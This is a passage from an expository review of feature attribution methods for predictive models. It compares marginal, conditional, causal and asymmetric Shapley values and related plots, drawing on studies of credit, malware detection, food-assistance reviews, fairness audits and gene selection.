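| Marginal | Never | More than 50% |
| Conditional | More than 30% | Not robust in theory, but exact values change little |
| Confined to the region | 4% | About 10% |

The alteration hardly affects conditional replacement, because the method gives only about 0.1% of its weight to records outside the region. The researchers used the exact conditional distributions, so the method's errors for the original predictor come from how it is defined. "Error" here means a departure from the marginal ranking for the original predictor, so by that standard the 4% error results from confining the method to the region.

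The researchers also built a predictor for the COMPAS data that used only race on realistic records. On other records it used two made-up columns that were correlated with race. Under both marginal and conditional Shapley values, a made-up column ranked first for more defendants than race did. The confined version ranked race first for most defendants and a made-up column first for none. The test favoured this version because the predictor changed its behaviour at the boundary of the same region that the method used. An auditor facing a dishonest developer would have to guess where that boundary was.

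A smaller region gives more protection against such tricks but moves the attributions further from the effects of setting inputs. If the region is thin enough, the method no longer differs from conditional replacement. For example, when two yes-or-no features are always equal, holding the unused input at 1 leaves only one plausible record, so that input gets the same attribution of 1/4 as before. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy falls most when the region is sparse or has few dimensions.

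An analyst who knows exactly which combinations are impossible doesn't need to estimate a region. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) takes rules from the database behind a table, such as the rule that age determines life stage. In its loan example, a 35-year-old can't be "older", so the method never creates that record. The method was tested with a predictor that, for valid records, used only age. Marginal replacement broke the rule in 31.8% of the subsets it evaluated, confinement to an estimated region in 5.1%, and estimated conditional replacement in 4.8%. RelShap never broke it and always ranked age above life stage.

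Conditional replacement stays on the data manifold only if the estimated distribution is right, as the 4.8% illustrates. Rules can also be wrong. RelShap can search a table for columns that always determine others, but Lee and colleagues warn that a small table may contain such patterns by chance.

### Training again without a feature

Retraining avoids replacement values. The analyst trains a new predictor without the feature and measures how much accuracy falls. To compute Shapley values this way, the analyst trains one predictor on each subset S of the features and uses that predictor's accuracy as v(S).

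Frye and colleagues did this with the drug survey, training 1,024 random forests to predict LSD use from subsets of the ten features. The resulting attributions agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the single forest trained on all ten. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If a predictor returns the true probability P(y | x), then averaging it over the missing features gives

E[P(y | X) | X_S = x_S] = P(y | x_S)

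which is what a perfect predictor trained only on the features in S would return.

The agreement depends on the original predictor being good. Suppose a faulty program returns a 30% chance of LSD use for everyone. Its conditional and marginal attributions are all 0, since no input affects the output. Retraining, like ROAR, measures what a new predictor can learn from the data, so it would still show that several features predict LSD use.

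That is useful to someone deciding which features to collect, but less so to an applicant who wants to know why a particular program rejected them. Retraining also can't distinguish the predictors a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2 from one another, because its result doesn't depend on a. If the two columns are copies, removing either one doesn't reduce accuracy, so the simple version scores both at zero even when the measurement they share is all that matters. The Shapley version splits the credit equally, but requires training over a million predictors for 20 features.

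The drug survey result also suggests a drawback of conditional Shapley values. If they match the results of retraining whenever the predictor is accurate, they mostly describe which features are informative, which an analyst could have learned from the data without the predictor.

### Copies that dilute the credit

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove how conditional Shapley values depend on redundant features. Suppose m features carry exactly the same information and the predictor uses only one of them. Revealing any of the m reveals the rest, so the first one in an ordering gets all the credit and the others add nothing. Each feature comes first in 1/m of the orderings, so each gets

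φ = [f(x) − E[f(X)]] / m

If an engineer adds nine unused copies of an input to the table, that input's attribution falls to a tenth of what it was, even though the model's outputs haven't changed.

For an unused feature that is only correlated with a used one, they give a general formula. If the predictor is g(B) and ignores the other feature R, then R's attribution at R = r is

φ_R = ½ · (E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)])

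Mohseni and colleagues point out that the sign of this attribution can depend on the data set. Suppose a malware detector's average output is 0.5 and it ignores whether a file has a digital signature. If its output averages 0.3 for signed files in one collection, the signature's attribution is −0.1. In another collection, where criminals have stolen signing certificates and the average for signed files is 0.7, the attribution is +0.1. To an analyst, the same detector would appear to count a signature as evidence against malware one year and as evidence for it the next.

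Mohseni and colleagues then added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018, a dataset of measurements from Windows programs. The formula predicts that the originals should lose half their attribution when 20 features are each copied once. In a detector built with LightGBM, a boosted-tree library, the originals' total attribution fell 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.06, and accuracy did not change.

That is very close to the prediction, but the rest of the experiment fits the formula less well. With up to 100 added copies, the loss stayed at about 40–50%, although further copies of the same feature should have pushed it higher. With XGBoost, a similar program, results ranged from losses of over 80% for some groups of features to slight gains for others. Mohseni and colleagues attribute this to how the trees choose among identical columns when they split. Yet they describe the detectors as fixed, and a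 detector trained before the copies existed would have no splits on them. If they retrained the detectors, part of the loss came from the trees using the copies, and marginal replacement would also show this. The proof therefore supports the 1/m rule better than the measurements do.

The study doesn't recommend marginal replacement as a solution. Its measurements of each file's bytes, text strings and structure depend on one another, and Mohseni and colleagues prove that mixing such groups of measurements from different files produces a different distribution from that of real files. They argue that many of these mixtures are unlike any working program, though the proof doesn't show that every mixture is impossible.

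Grouping reduces dilution. Aas and colleagues cluster features by rank correlation and add up the attributions within each cluster, which turned the 28 bank features into 12 groups. If m copies are the only features, their shares add up to the full credit. With other features present, extra copies can still shift credit towards their group, because one of them tends to appear earlier in an ordering when there are more copies. Treating the whole group as a single player avoids this. Either way, the group's score doesn't show which member the predictor uses.

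### Whether an unused proxy deserves credit

Frye and colleagues consider it an advantage to credit an unused input when that input is sensitive. A developer can make the predictor infer gender from other features that determine it. As in the two-column example, this reduces gender's marginal attribution to zero without changing any decision about real people. Gender's conditional attribution stays the same.

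They demonstrated this with census data and a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained the network further, penalizing any change in output when they switched only the sex entry. The new network had the same accuracy as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Its marginal attribution for sex was zero, as intended, but its conditional attributions resembled those of the original.

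An auditor who saw only the marginal score might wrongly conclude that the network treats men and women alike. But the experiment doesn't show that the new network reconstructs sex from other inputs, because the two networks' predictions could also agree if the original made little use of sex. The conditional attribution would be similar in either case.

Suppose a company has equal numbers of men and women, and the men average 12 years of experience and the women 8. One pay program takes gender and years of experience as inputs and returns a score equal to the years of experience. Another takes gender and a uniform code that matches gender exactly, and uses the code to return 12 for men and 8 for women. Both programs ignore the gender input.

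The average score is 10 under both programs, and the average for men is 12. The formula for an unused feature therefore gives gender an attribution of ½ × (12 − 10) = 1 for every man under either program. One program uses a feature that is merely correlated with gender and that the employer may have good reason to reward, while the other pays people according to a copy of their gender. Under conditional replacement, gender's attribution alone doesn't show which program the company uses.

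Someone who objects to any difference in average pay may not mind this, since both programs produce one. But the auditor could then measure that difference more directly by reporting that men average 12 and women 8. The attribution halves the gap, and shrinks it further when somebody adds another copy of gender to the table.

The problem also occurs when the features are not exact copies and real cases can show which one matters. In Taufiq and colleagues' test, the two features often differed and the output always followed the first, yet conditional Shapley values frequently ranked the second higher.

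Marginal replacement also gives gender zero in both pay programs, but it assigns all the credit to experience in one and to the uniform code in the other. An auditor who knows what the code means can see the problem, but this is much harder when a program infers gender from a combination of many inputs, none of which looks suspicious by itself. The auditor can then compare real men and women with the same experience. The first program gives them equal scores, while the second gives the men 4 more.

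## Changing features in the world instead of inputs to the program

Someone who wants a higher predicted income has to change something about their life, not just an input to the predictor, and other features may change as a result. To work out what the predictor would then return, an analyst needs to know which features cause which.

Let X1 and X2 measure a person's schooling and possessions, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that schooling affects possessions,

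X2 = 0.5·X1 + noise

and that the predictor is f = x1 + 2·x2. Typing in a schooling value 1 unit higher adds 1 to the output. If the person actually gets 1 more unit of schooling, their possessions rise by 0.5 on average, and the output rises by 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The 1 that comes straight from the schooling input is schooling's direct effect on the output. The 1 that comes through possessions is its indirect effect.

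A world intervention can have the same effect as observing a feature or as setting an input, depending on the feature:

| Average change in output | Schooling 1 unit higher | Possessions 1 unit higher |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the input | 1 | 2 |
| Observing the feature | 2 | 2.5 |
| Changing the feature | 2 | 2 |

People with more possessions tend to have more schooling, which accounts for the extra 0.5 in the second row. Giving someone a refrigerator doesn't change their schooling, so changing possessions adds only 2.

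### Crediting causes that act through other features

Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, put world interventions into the Shapley formula by defining

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues use the same expression, but for them "do" changes only inputs, so the other inputs keep their overall distribution. Heskes and colleagues choose not to separate inputs from features, so the other features respond according to the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects.

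A person with x1 = x2 = 1 has an output of 3. Whichever of schooling and possessions comes first in the ordering adds 2, and the other adds the remaining 1, so each feature averages 1.5 over the two orderings.

Heskes and colleagues also split each step into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change from fixing the feature while the others keep their distribution, and the indirect part is the change from the resulting shift in that distribution. Schooling's direct part is 1 in both orders. Its indirect part is 1 if it comes first and 0 if possessions are already fixed, so its attribution of 1.5 is 1 direct plus 0.5 indirect. Marginal attributions contain only direct effects, so Heskes and colleagues object that they ignore root causes that act mainly through other features, such as genetic markers, even though people usually give such causes credit.

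In the same year, *Asymmetric Shapley values*, by Frye, Rowat and Feige, used causal knowledge in another way. Their method keeps conditional replacement but averages only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the example this leaves one order, so schooling gets 2 and possessions get 1. The method gives up Shapley's rule that players who contribute identically get identical shares, so that a feature that completely determines another can get all the credit.

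They tried this on census data with 12 features, using a neural network that predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000. They required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, which include education, occupation and marital status. This rule keeps one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the network's accuracy, because it helps predict several features the network relies on.

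Analysts can also reverse the order to test for discrimination. Suppose men and women apply to different university departments, and some departments are harder to get into. If department comes before gender in every order, gender gets credit only for what department doesn't explain. This makes sense if the auditor accepts department as a fair reason for different admission rates.

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a predictor that ignores its first input. The table shows the results of their formulas for f = 2·x2, again with x1 = x2 = 1 and with x2 averaging 0.5 when x1 = 1. Each cell gives the attribution for x1, then for x2.

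| Why the features are dependent | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first causes the second | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |
| The second causes the first | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Each affects the other | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |

All four situations can produce the same data, so an analyst can't calculate the last two columns from the data and the predictor alone. Obesity and sleep apnea, for example, might share a genetic cause, or each might make the other worse.

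When two features are dependent only because of a hidden common cause, changing one in the world leaves the other unchanged, so causal attributions equal marginal ones. The analyst still has to query the predictor on the same rare combinations of features, so intervening in the world doesn't remove the problem of extrapolation.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) criticises both causal and asymmetric Shapley values. When possessions come first in the ordering, causal Shapley values credit them with the full 2, although schooling produced some of those possessions. Asymmetric values avoid this, but they always put schooling first, so it never gets a share of any joint effect that appears once possessions are known.

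The paper's solution is to attribute the output to arrows in the graph instead of features. The schooling example has three arrows: from schooling to possessions, from schooling to the output, and from possessions to the output. The analyst fixes the value passing along each arrow, one at a time, in every order that puts the schooling-to-possessions arrow before the possessions-to-output arrow. A feature's attribution is the total for the arrows that leave it. For the person with x1 = x2 = 1, each arrow contributes 1, so schooling gets 2 and possessions get 1, as with asymmetric values. The two methods can differ when the predictor combines its inputs in a more complicated way, such as by multiplying them.

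### Plots in which the other features respond

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, generalise partial dependence plots in a similar way. Household B from the earlier table has 8 years of schooling, 3 appliances and a predicted income of 25 under f = 2·x1 + 3·x2. Suppose each extra year of schooling causes a household to own half an appliance more. To find B's predicted income with 12 years of schooling, the analyst does the following:

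1. Work out what B's other circumstances contribute. Half of 8 is 4, and B owns 3 appliances, so they contribute −1.
2. Set schooling to 12.
3. Recalculate the features that schooling affects, leaving the other circumstances alone. B now owns 6 − 1 = 5 appliances.
4. Run the predictor, which returns 39.

Repeating this for every household and averaging the outputs gives one point of a total dependence plot. In a partial dependence plot, B would still have 3 appliances and its output would be 33.

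Loftus and colleagues prove that if the analyst also returns every affected feature to its recorded value, the result is exactly the ICE curve for that household. Partial dependence plots therefore have a precise causal meaning, whatever the causal graph is. They show a feature's direct effect on the predictor's output, but not its effect on the real quantity that the output estimates.

Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. In a simulation by Loftus and colleagues, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect a graduate's starting salary S:

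F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

With funding fixed, raising parental income from 0 to 1.5 lowers the average salary by 2.25. When funding responds to parental income, the same increase raises the average salary by 4.5. The salaries predicted by a random forest trained on these data rose with parental income when funding was fixed, although the true average falls. The training data probably contained too few cases in which one feature changed without the other.

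The signs also differed when Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of proteins in human cells, where biologists have mapped many of the causal links. The network predicted the level of one protein from the others. As the protein PKA increased, the network's output fell in the partial dependence, ALE and SHAP plots but rose in the total dependence plot. A biologist who used any of the first three plots to predict how raising PKA would change the network's output would get the direction wrong.

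The plots can also show the effect of a feature that the predictor never receives, as long as the causal graph connects it to some of the inputs. For example, an auditor could study how gender affects the output of a program that has no gender field.

### When the effect on the output is also an effect on the outcome

A total dependence plot for schooling shows how a household's predicted income would change if schooling changed, but its actual income might change by a different amount or not at all. For example, a model may predict a higher income for a household that owns a refrigerator because people with higher incomes buy refrigerators. Giving refrigerators away would then raise predicted incomes without raising actual ones.

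Loftus and colleagues cite a result by Zhao and Hastie that gives conditions under which a partial dependence plot shows a feature's total effect on the real outcome. The other inputs must satisfy Pearl's backdoor criterion. Roughly, they must account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and the feature must not affect any of them. For two features, the average outcome Y after changing the first is then

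E[Y | do(X1 = z)] = Σ E[Y | X1 = z, X2 = x2] · P(X2 = x2)

If the predictor returns E[Y | X1 = z, X2 = x2], the right-hand side is the marginal expectation. Marginal replacement is then the correct way to adjust for dependence, although critics describe it as ignoring dependence. The predictor must be accurate for every combination in the sum, including rare ones. In the schooling example, the criterion fails because schooling affects possessions.

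This reading also fails when a hidden common cause affects both the feature and the outcome. Hot weather, for example, raises both ice cream sales and drownings. Suppose that, in suitable units, sales equal heat plus independent noise, drownings equal heat, and heat and the noise both have variance 1. A linear predictor given only sales learns f = 0.5 × sales. Raising the sales input by 1 raises the predicted drownings by 0.5, but closing every ice cream shop would not prevent any drownings. If the predictor also received the temperature, its weight on sales would be 0. Without temperature records, more data on sales and drownings doesn't fix this.

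Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask only whether a feature is a direct cause of the outcome. For a yes-or-no feature, they set the input to 1 and then to 0, keep the other inputs fixed, and average the difference in output over all cases. They prove that the average is nonzero for the direct causes and zero for all other features under four conditions:

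- There are no hidden variables.
- The outcome doesn't affect any of the features.
- Every independence in the data reflects the causal graph, not a coincidence such as two effects that cancel.
- The predictor returns the true probability of the outcome for every combination of inputs.

An analyst doesn't need to know how the features affect one another. For 80 features, the second condition requires only 80 judgements, whereas a full causal order requires one for each of 3,160 pairs.

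The theorem becomes weaker when there are hidden variables. Ice cream sales get a nonzero score because they are a proxy for heat, and Cheng and colleagues count such proxies as correct answers. Counting them is reasonable for checking whether a predictor relies on sensible information, but not for deciding what to change. With some patterns of hidden causes, features that are neither direct causes nor proxies for one also get nonzero scores.

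Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data. They report that when no variables were hidden, the direct causes and the features with nonzero scores matched nearly 100%. When they hid six direct causes that had no observed causes or effects among the features, the match fell to about 70%. Their formula for the match can't produce a value below 100%, so these figures are probably the share of true direct causes that got a nonzero score. If so, they don't show how many other features also got one.

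The fourth condition is also hard to meet. On simulated car insurance data, a logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. The regression's six highest-scoring inputs all described direct causes of the cost, but the forest ranked accident severity, which isn't a direct cause, above theft.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, deal with outcomes that affect the features. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose G depends on the carbohydrates C in the breakfast and on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0):

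G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

Eating carbohydrates also raises glucose, so among patients with the same test result, those who ate more carbohydrates are less likely to have diabetes. Under Martin and Haufe's assumptions, a patient with a glucose reading of 125 has a 96% probability of diabetes if carbohydrate intake C is 20 and a 4% probability if C is 60. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a high-carbohydrate breakfast a negative attribution, which a careless reader could take to mean that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

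To prevent this, Martin and Haufe treat the other features as the context in which they assess each feature. They set the context S by a world intervention and only observe the feature of interest:

E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

If someone sets a patient's glucose artificially, the glucose level is no longer evidence of diabetes, so the breakfast has nothing to explain away and its attribution is zero. Zero is the right answer to whether breakfast by itself is informative about diabetes, but it would poorly describe a predictor whose output falls from 96% to 4% because of the breakfast.

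### Reviews of food assistance

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) measured how much explanations change when they ignore links among the inputs. They studied the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest US food-assistance program. Officials re-investigate a sample of households each year to check for errors in the original decisions. Because these reviews are expensive, a predictor could help choose which households to review.

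Strobel and colleagues trained a neural network on 30,639 households to predict whether a review would find an error. The network had 20 yes-or-no inputs. Ten came from the household's record, such as whether the household included an elderly member. The other ten followed from these under a simplified version of the federal rules. For example, a household passes the gross income test if its income is low enough or it includes an elderly or disabled member.

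By their definition, a cause of a decision is a set of features whose change would reverse the decision, possibly while some other features are held at their actual values. The set must also be minimal, meaning no smaller part of it would be enough. The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct combinations of features. For each combination, Strobel and colleagues listed every cause twice, once updating the ten derived features according to the rules and once treating all 20 features as independent.

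The median number of causes was 23 with the rules and 50 without them. The researchers then applied the rules to the 1,118 causes they had found without them:

| Result with the rules applied | Causes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change no longer reversed the decision | 167 | 14.9% |
| Exact match with a cause on the first list | 166 | 14.8% |
| The change reversed the decision but was not on the first list | 785 | 70.2% |

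They call the first group spurious. The causes in the last group probably contained more changes than necessary, because the rules would have made some of those changes automatically.

The 14.9% spurious share may not apply elsewhere. The network was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.3% for always guessing the more common answer. The simplified rules also leave out deductions and state waivers. On randomly generated causal graphs, the spurious share was 5.0%, but treating the features as independent also missed two-thirds of the true causes.

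The features in the food-assistance study are linked by definitions in regulations, not by causal effects in people's lives. A defender of interventional probing can handle these links by explaining the whole pipeline and recalculating the derived columns, as in the earlier example with a product column. The study is strong evidence for doing that, but it provides little evidence about links like the one between schooling and possessions.

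### Advice to people who want a different decision

Links between features matter most to people who plan to act on an explanation. In the earlier lending example, household B could reach the required predicted income of 30 with three more years of schooling. If the household also gains half an appliance with each year of schooling, two years are enough, because 2 × 10 + 3 × 4 = 32. In other cases, the suggested change may be too small. Someone who spends two years studying is also two years older and may have less work experience, and both may lower the prediction.

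Advice based on changing one input can leave a rating unchanged, as in a bank example invented by Strobel and colleagues. The bank's network rates an applicant as high risk, with a score of 0.66 against a threshold of 0.5. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and a negative cash flow, with no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. Changing only the cash flow input brings the score below the threshold. But in the example's causal model, correcting this applicant's cash flow also creates unsecured exposure, and the rating stays high. Cutting expenses instead would lower the score to 0.41.

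Strobel and colleagues still count negative cash flow as a cause, because their definition allows them to hold unsecured exposure at its actual value. The applicant can't necessarily do that. Even an explanation based on the right causal graph can therefore be bad advice, unless the analyst leaves out changes that work only if something else stays fixed. The researchers don't claim that their causes are the most useful ones to act on.

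Following advice that changes the lender's decision may not improve an applicant's ability to repay. Household B could also qualify by buying two more appliances, which would leave it with less money to repay the loan.

### When nobody knows the causal graph

If parental wealth explains why schooling and appliances rise together, more schooling won't bring B any appliances. After two more years of schooling, B's predicted income will be 29, and the lender will still refuse. The same data can fit either explanation, so the advice is reliable only if the analyst's assumptions about the cause are correct.

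Frye, Rowat and Feige write that people almost never know the full causal model behind a machine-learning data set, which may have hundreds or thousands of features. They therefore designed their method to work with only a few known causal relationships. Loftus and colleagues' plots also need only part of the causal graph, namely the features that the plotted feature affects.

Algorithms that infer a graph from data can often determine only part of it. In a 2023 version of their paper, Loftus and colleagues applied one to measurements of breast tumours. It found a link between the uniformity of the cells' size and the uniformity of their shape but couldn't determine its direction. A plot for shape has to include the resulting changes in size if shape affects size, but not if size affects shape. Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the curves for several plausible graphs and showing the range.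 The range reflects the uncertainty, but it may be too wide to be useful, and it can still exclude the true curve if every candidate graph leaves out the same hidden cause.

An analyst needs none of this knowledge to set inputs and can find their direct effect on the output by running the program. Defenders of interventional probing can therefore accept everything that causal methods reveal about the world and reply that these methods answer a different question. When f = 2·x2 and schooling affects possessions, schooling's causal attribution is 0.5 although the program never uses the schooling field. An engineer who wanted to know which fields the program uses would get the wrong answer. Heskes and colleagues don't dispute this, since they meant to include causal relationships from outside the program.

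In the first example, where f = x1 + 2·x2, a marginal analysis correctly shows that raising the schooling input by 1 adds 1 to the output. But it would be a mistake to tell a student that another unit of schooling will raise their predicted income by only 1.

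## Choosing a method by the question asked

People with different questions about the same predictor can need different attributions, so the defenders of marginal and conditional replacement may not disagree. Chen and colleagues take this view. They recommend marginal attributions to someone who wants to be "true to the model", such as a loan applicant asking why a bank's program rejected her, and conditional attributions to someone who wants to be "true to the data", such as a biologist who fits a predictor only to learn which genes matter. They support this with three studies, all of linear models.

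### Mortality, loans and genes

Chen and colleagues used US health surveys of 25,535 people to train a model that uses age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict whether someone will die within five years. Body mass index (BMI) was not an input to the model, but they explained the model both with and without BMI on the list of features. BMI's marginal attributions were zero, as the sensitivity axiom requires, but its conditional attributions were nonzero, and including it made the other features look relatively less important even though the model had not changed.

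The researchers say this could help expose a model that relies on proxies for a sensitive feature its developers excluded. They add that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies. The study shows how the two versions differ, but it has no correct answer to judge them against.

In the loan study, Chen and colleagues measured success by how quickly an applicant's predicted risk of default fell as they changed the inputs. They trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by attribution and set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time from the top. After each change, they recorded the predicted log odds of default (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment). Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

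In a logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, so an input's marginal attribution, β_i·(x_i − μ_i), is exactly how far the log odds fall when someone sets that input to its average. Setting inputs to their averages in order of marginal attribution, largest first, therefore makes the largest reductions first, and no other order can lower the log odds faster.

The earlier predictor f = 3·x1 + x2 has two features that average 0 and have a correlation of 0.8. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the output is 5, the marginal attributions are 3 and 2, and the conditional attributions are 1 and 4. Setting the first input to 0 lowers the output by 3, while setting the second to 0 lowers it by only 2, even though the second has the larger conditional attribution.

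Which ranking is the better guide depends on the rule for changing inputs. If someone instead sets an input to its expected value given the other one, the conditional ranking is better. Under this rule, changing the first input raises it from 1 to 1.6 and increases the output by 1.8. Changing the second lowers it from 2 to 0.8 and reduces the output by 1.2.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, tested two rules for replacing feature values on a linear model of Boston house prices. They imagined a mayor who wants to raise prices by changing the features that lower them most. When they replaced values with ordinary averages, marginal attributions worked best, as in the loan study. When they used averages given the features not yet changed, a different set of scores that they had derived themselves worked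 best. They point out that both results follow from the formulas.

The loan study confirms that marginal attributions describe what happens when someone changes a linear model's inputs one at a time. It doesn't show that these attributions help applicants, who may be unable to change one feature without affecting others. Working out those effects requires a causal graph, which neither version uses.

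In the third study, the simulated drug response described earlier, conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 relevant genes from a lasso model than interventional attributions did, because they gave some credit to genes that lasso had dropped. Both did better than a random ranking. A scientist choosing genes for further tests may prefer conditional attributions for this reason, even though they must also give some credit to correlated genes that have no effect.

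A scientist can get much the same benefit as conditional replacement by changing the model instead. Marginal attributions for an elastic net, which spreads weight among correlated genes, worked about as well as conditional attributions for lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds on a laptop, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional calculation. A biologist who doesn't care about a particular model can train a more suitable one, but an auditor can't because the bank's model is the one under investigation.

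### More than two questions

The two slogans are less exact than they sound. Michiels and colleagues object that conditional attributions depend on the model as well as the data. Marginal attributions also depend partly on the population.

Chen and colleagues hope researchers will eventually avoid the choice by rewriting models in terms of independent quantities, for which the two versions agree. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, an analyst could use x1 and the part of x2 that x1 doesn't predict, which is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. The predictor becomes 3.8·x1 plus that part, and the attributions are 3.8 and 1.2.

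The analyst could equally well start from x2 and use the part of x1 that x2 doesn't predict, which is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The attributions are then 6.8 for x2 and −1.8 for the remainder of x1. Both rewritings use independent quantities, but they give x1 attributions of opposite sign. Averaging them gives 1 for x1 and 4 for x2, the conditional Shapley values. An analyst who rewrites the model therefore still has to choose which feature comes first, instead of choosing a replacement.

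A request for a "faithful" explanation is also ambiguous. A patient who asks why she is at high risk of a stroke may want to know why the program returned a high number or what is wrong with her body. An analyst can investigate the first question by running the program again with different inputs, but the second is harder because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared with lower blood pressure, and other causes may be unmeasured.

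Freiesleben (2023), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, adds a second distinction. An explanation may concern the model or the thing it models, and in either case it may describe associations or causes. He imagines four users of a stroke predictor:

- A physician who disagrees with a prediction wants to know which features the model relied on.
- An insurer wants to be sure that customers can't game the model.
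- A scientist wants to discover new predictors of stroke.
- A patient wants to know how to lower her risk.

Marginal attributions suit the physician fairly well, and conditional attributions may help the scientist. The insurer needs to know how the model responds to deliberately misleading records, including ones unlike any real patient's, and an average over ordinary replacement values could miss a weakness. The patient needs to know what would change her health, and neither kind of attribution can show this without causal assumptions. Choosing only between being true to the model and being true to the data therefore leaves out the insurer and the patient.

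### The case against both versions

Kumar and colleagues doubt that choosing between marginal and conditional replacement is enough. They call the choice a "catch-22" because marginal replacement relies on unrealistic inputs and conditional replacement requires a model of how the features are related. They also describe problems that remain when the features are independent and the two methods agree.

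Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average 0, so f = x1·x2. Fixing one input and averaging over the other gives 0, so the Shapley formula always splits the output equally. At x1 = 10 and x2 = 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5. But raising x2 by 1 would add 10 to the output, while raising x1 by 1 would add only 0.1. The equal split is a defensible way to divide credit, since neither input alone changes the average output, but it doesn't help someone decide which input to change.

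Their other example has a single input, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the predictor f = 2 − (x − 1)². The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the input's attribution there is 2. This output is the maximum, so any change to x would lower it, but a person might take the large positive attribution as a reason to increase x further.

Kumar and colleagues also review research on how people use feature importance scores. In one study, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In another, managers judged a model useful because the features with high importance matched their intuitions.

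"Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures" concludes that the Shapley framework is "ill-suited as a general solution to the problem of quantifying feature importance". It favors methods designed for specific uses, and accepts Shapley values only in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

This partly agrees with Chen and colleagues, since both groups want analysts to start from the intended use. But the best answer to a precise question may not be an attribution. Kumar and colleagues mention data scientists who want to know whether including a feature would improve a model's accuracy. These data scientists can train the model with and without the feature. An auditor who wants to know whether a program uses the gender column can change the gender entry and check whether the output changes. A Shapley value would combine the relevant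 comparison with many others that don't address the question.

The criticism is weaker for linear predictors, where marginal attributions do show the effect of moving each input to its average.

### Reporting two parts of one attribution

Michiels and colleagues would rather give users both kinds of information. Their example is a predictor that returns its first input and ignores its second. In a court, the first input might be previous convictions and the second might be race, and a defendant should be able to see that the program ignores race. In a hospital, where the inputs might be a high heart rate and obesity, they argue that a patient should see part of the prediction attributed to obesity, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and therefore the predicted risk of a heart attack.

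Their method splits each step of the conditional Shapley calculation in two. Suppose the analyst has already revealed the inputs in S and now reveals input i:

setting part = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | X_S = x_S] − E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

dependent part = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S, X_i = x_i] − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

The setting part is the effect of entering x_i while the unrevealed inputs keep their distribution given S. The dependent part is the further effect of updating that distribution to account for x_i. Heskes and colleagues had split causal Shapley values in a similar way, but this version needs no causal graph.

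In the court example, suppose race and previous convictions are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree 70% of the time. For a defendant with both equal to 1, previous convictions get a setting part of 0.4 and a dependent part of 0, while race gets a setting part of 0 and a dependent part of 0.1. The defendant can see from these values that entering a different race would not change the output, but that race is still informative about it.

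This does not reproduce the marginal attributions, however, which are 0.5 and 0. The gap can be much larger, as in the earlier example with f = 3·x1 + x2:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal attribution | 3 | 2 |
| Conditional attribution | 1 | 4 |
| Setting part | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Dependent part | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The two parts add up to the conditional attribution, but the setting part ranks x2 above x1, while the marginal attribution ranks x1 above x2. Half of the setting part for x1 comes from the order in which x2 is already known. In that order, the expected value of x1 given x2 = 2 is 1.6, so its actual value of 1 counts as low. Michiels and colleagues say that their decomposition gives insight equivalent to that of marginal attributions. This is true for an input the predictor ignores, whose setting part is always zero, but too strong for other inputs. A user who wants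 the marginal attributions has to compute them separately.

The dependent part also can't justify the hospital's advice. It would still be 0.1 if a high heart rate caused obesity or if an illness caused both, and in those cases losing weight might not affect the heart rate. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive, but they use associations because causal relations are often unknown. They admit that they validated the method mostly through theory and their own intuition, and that experts in other fields may not care about the distinction it draws.

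### What analysts found clear

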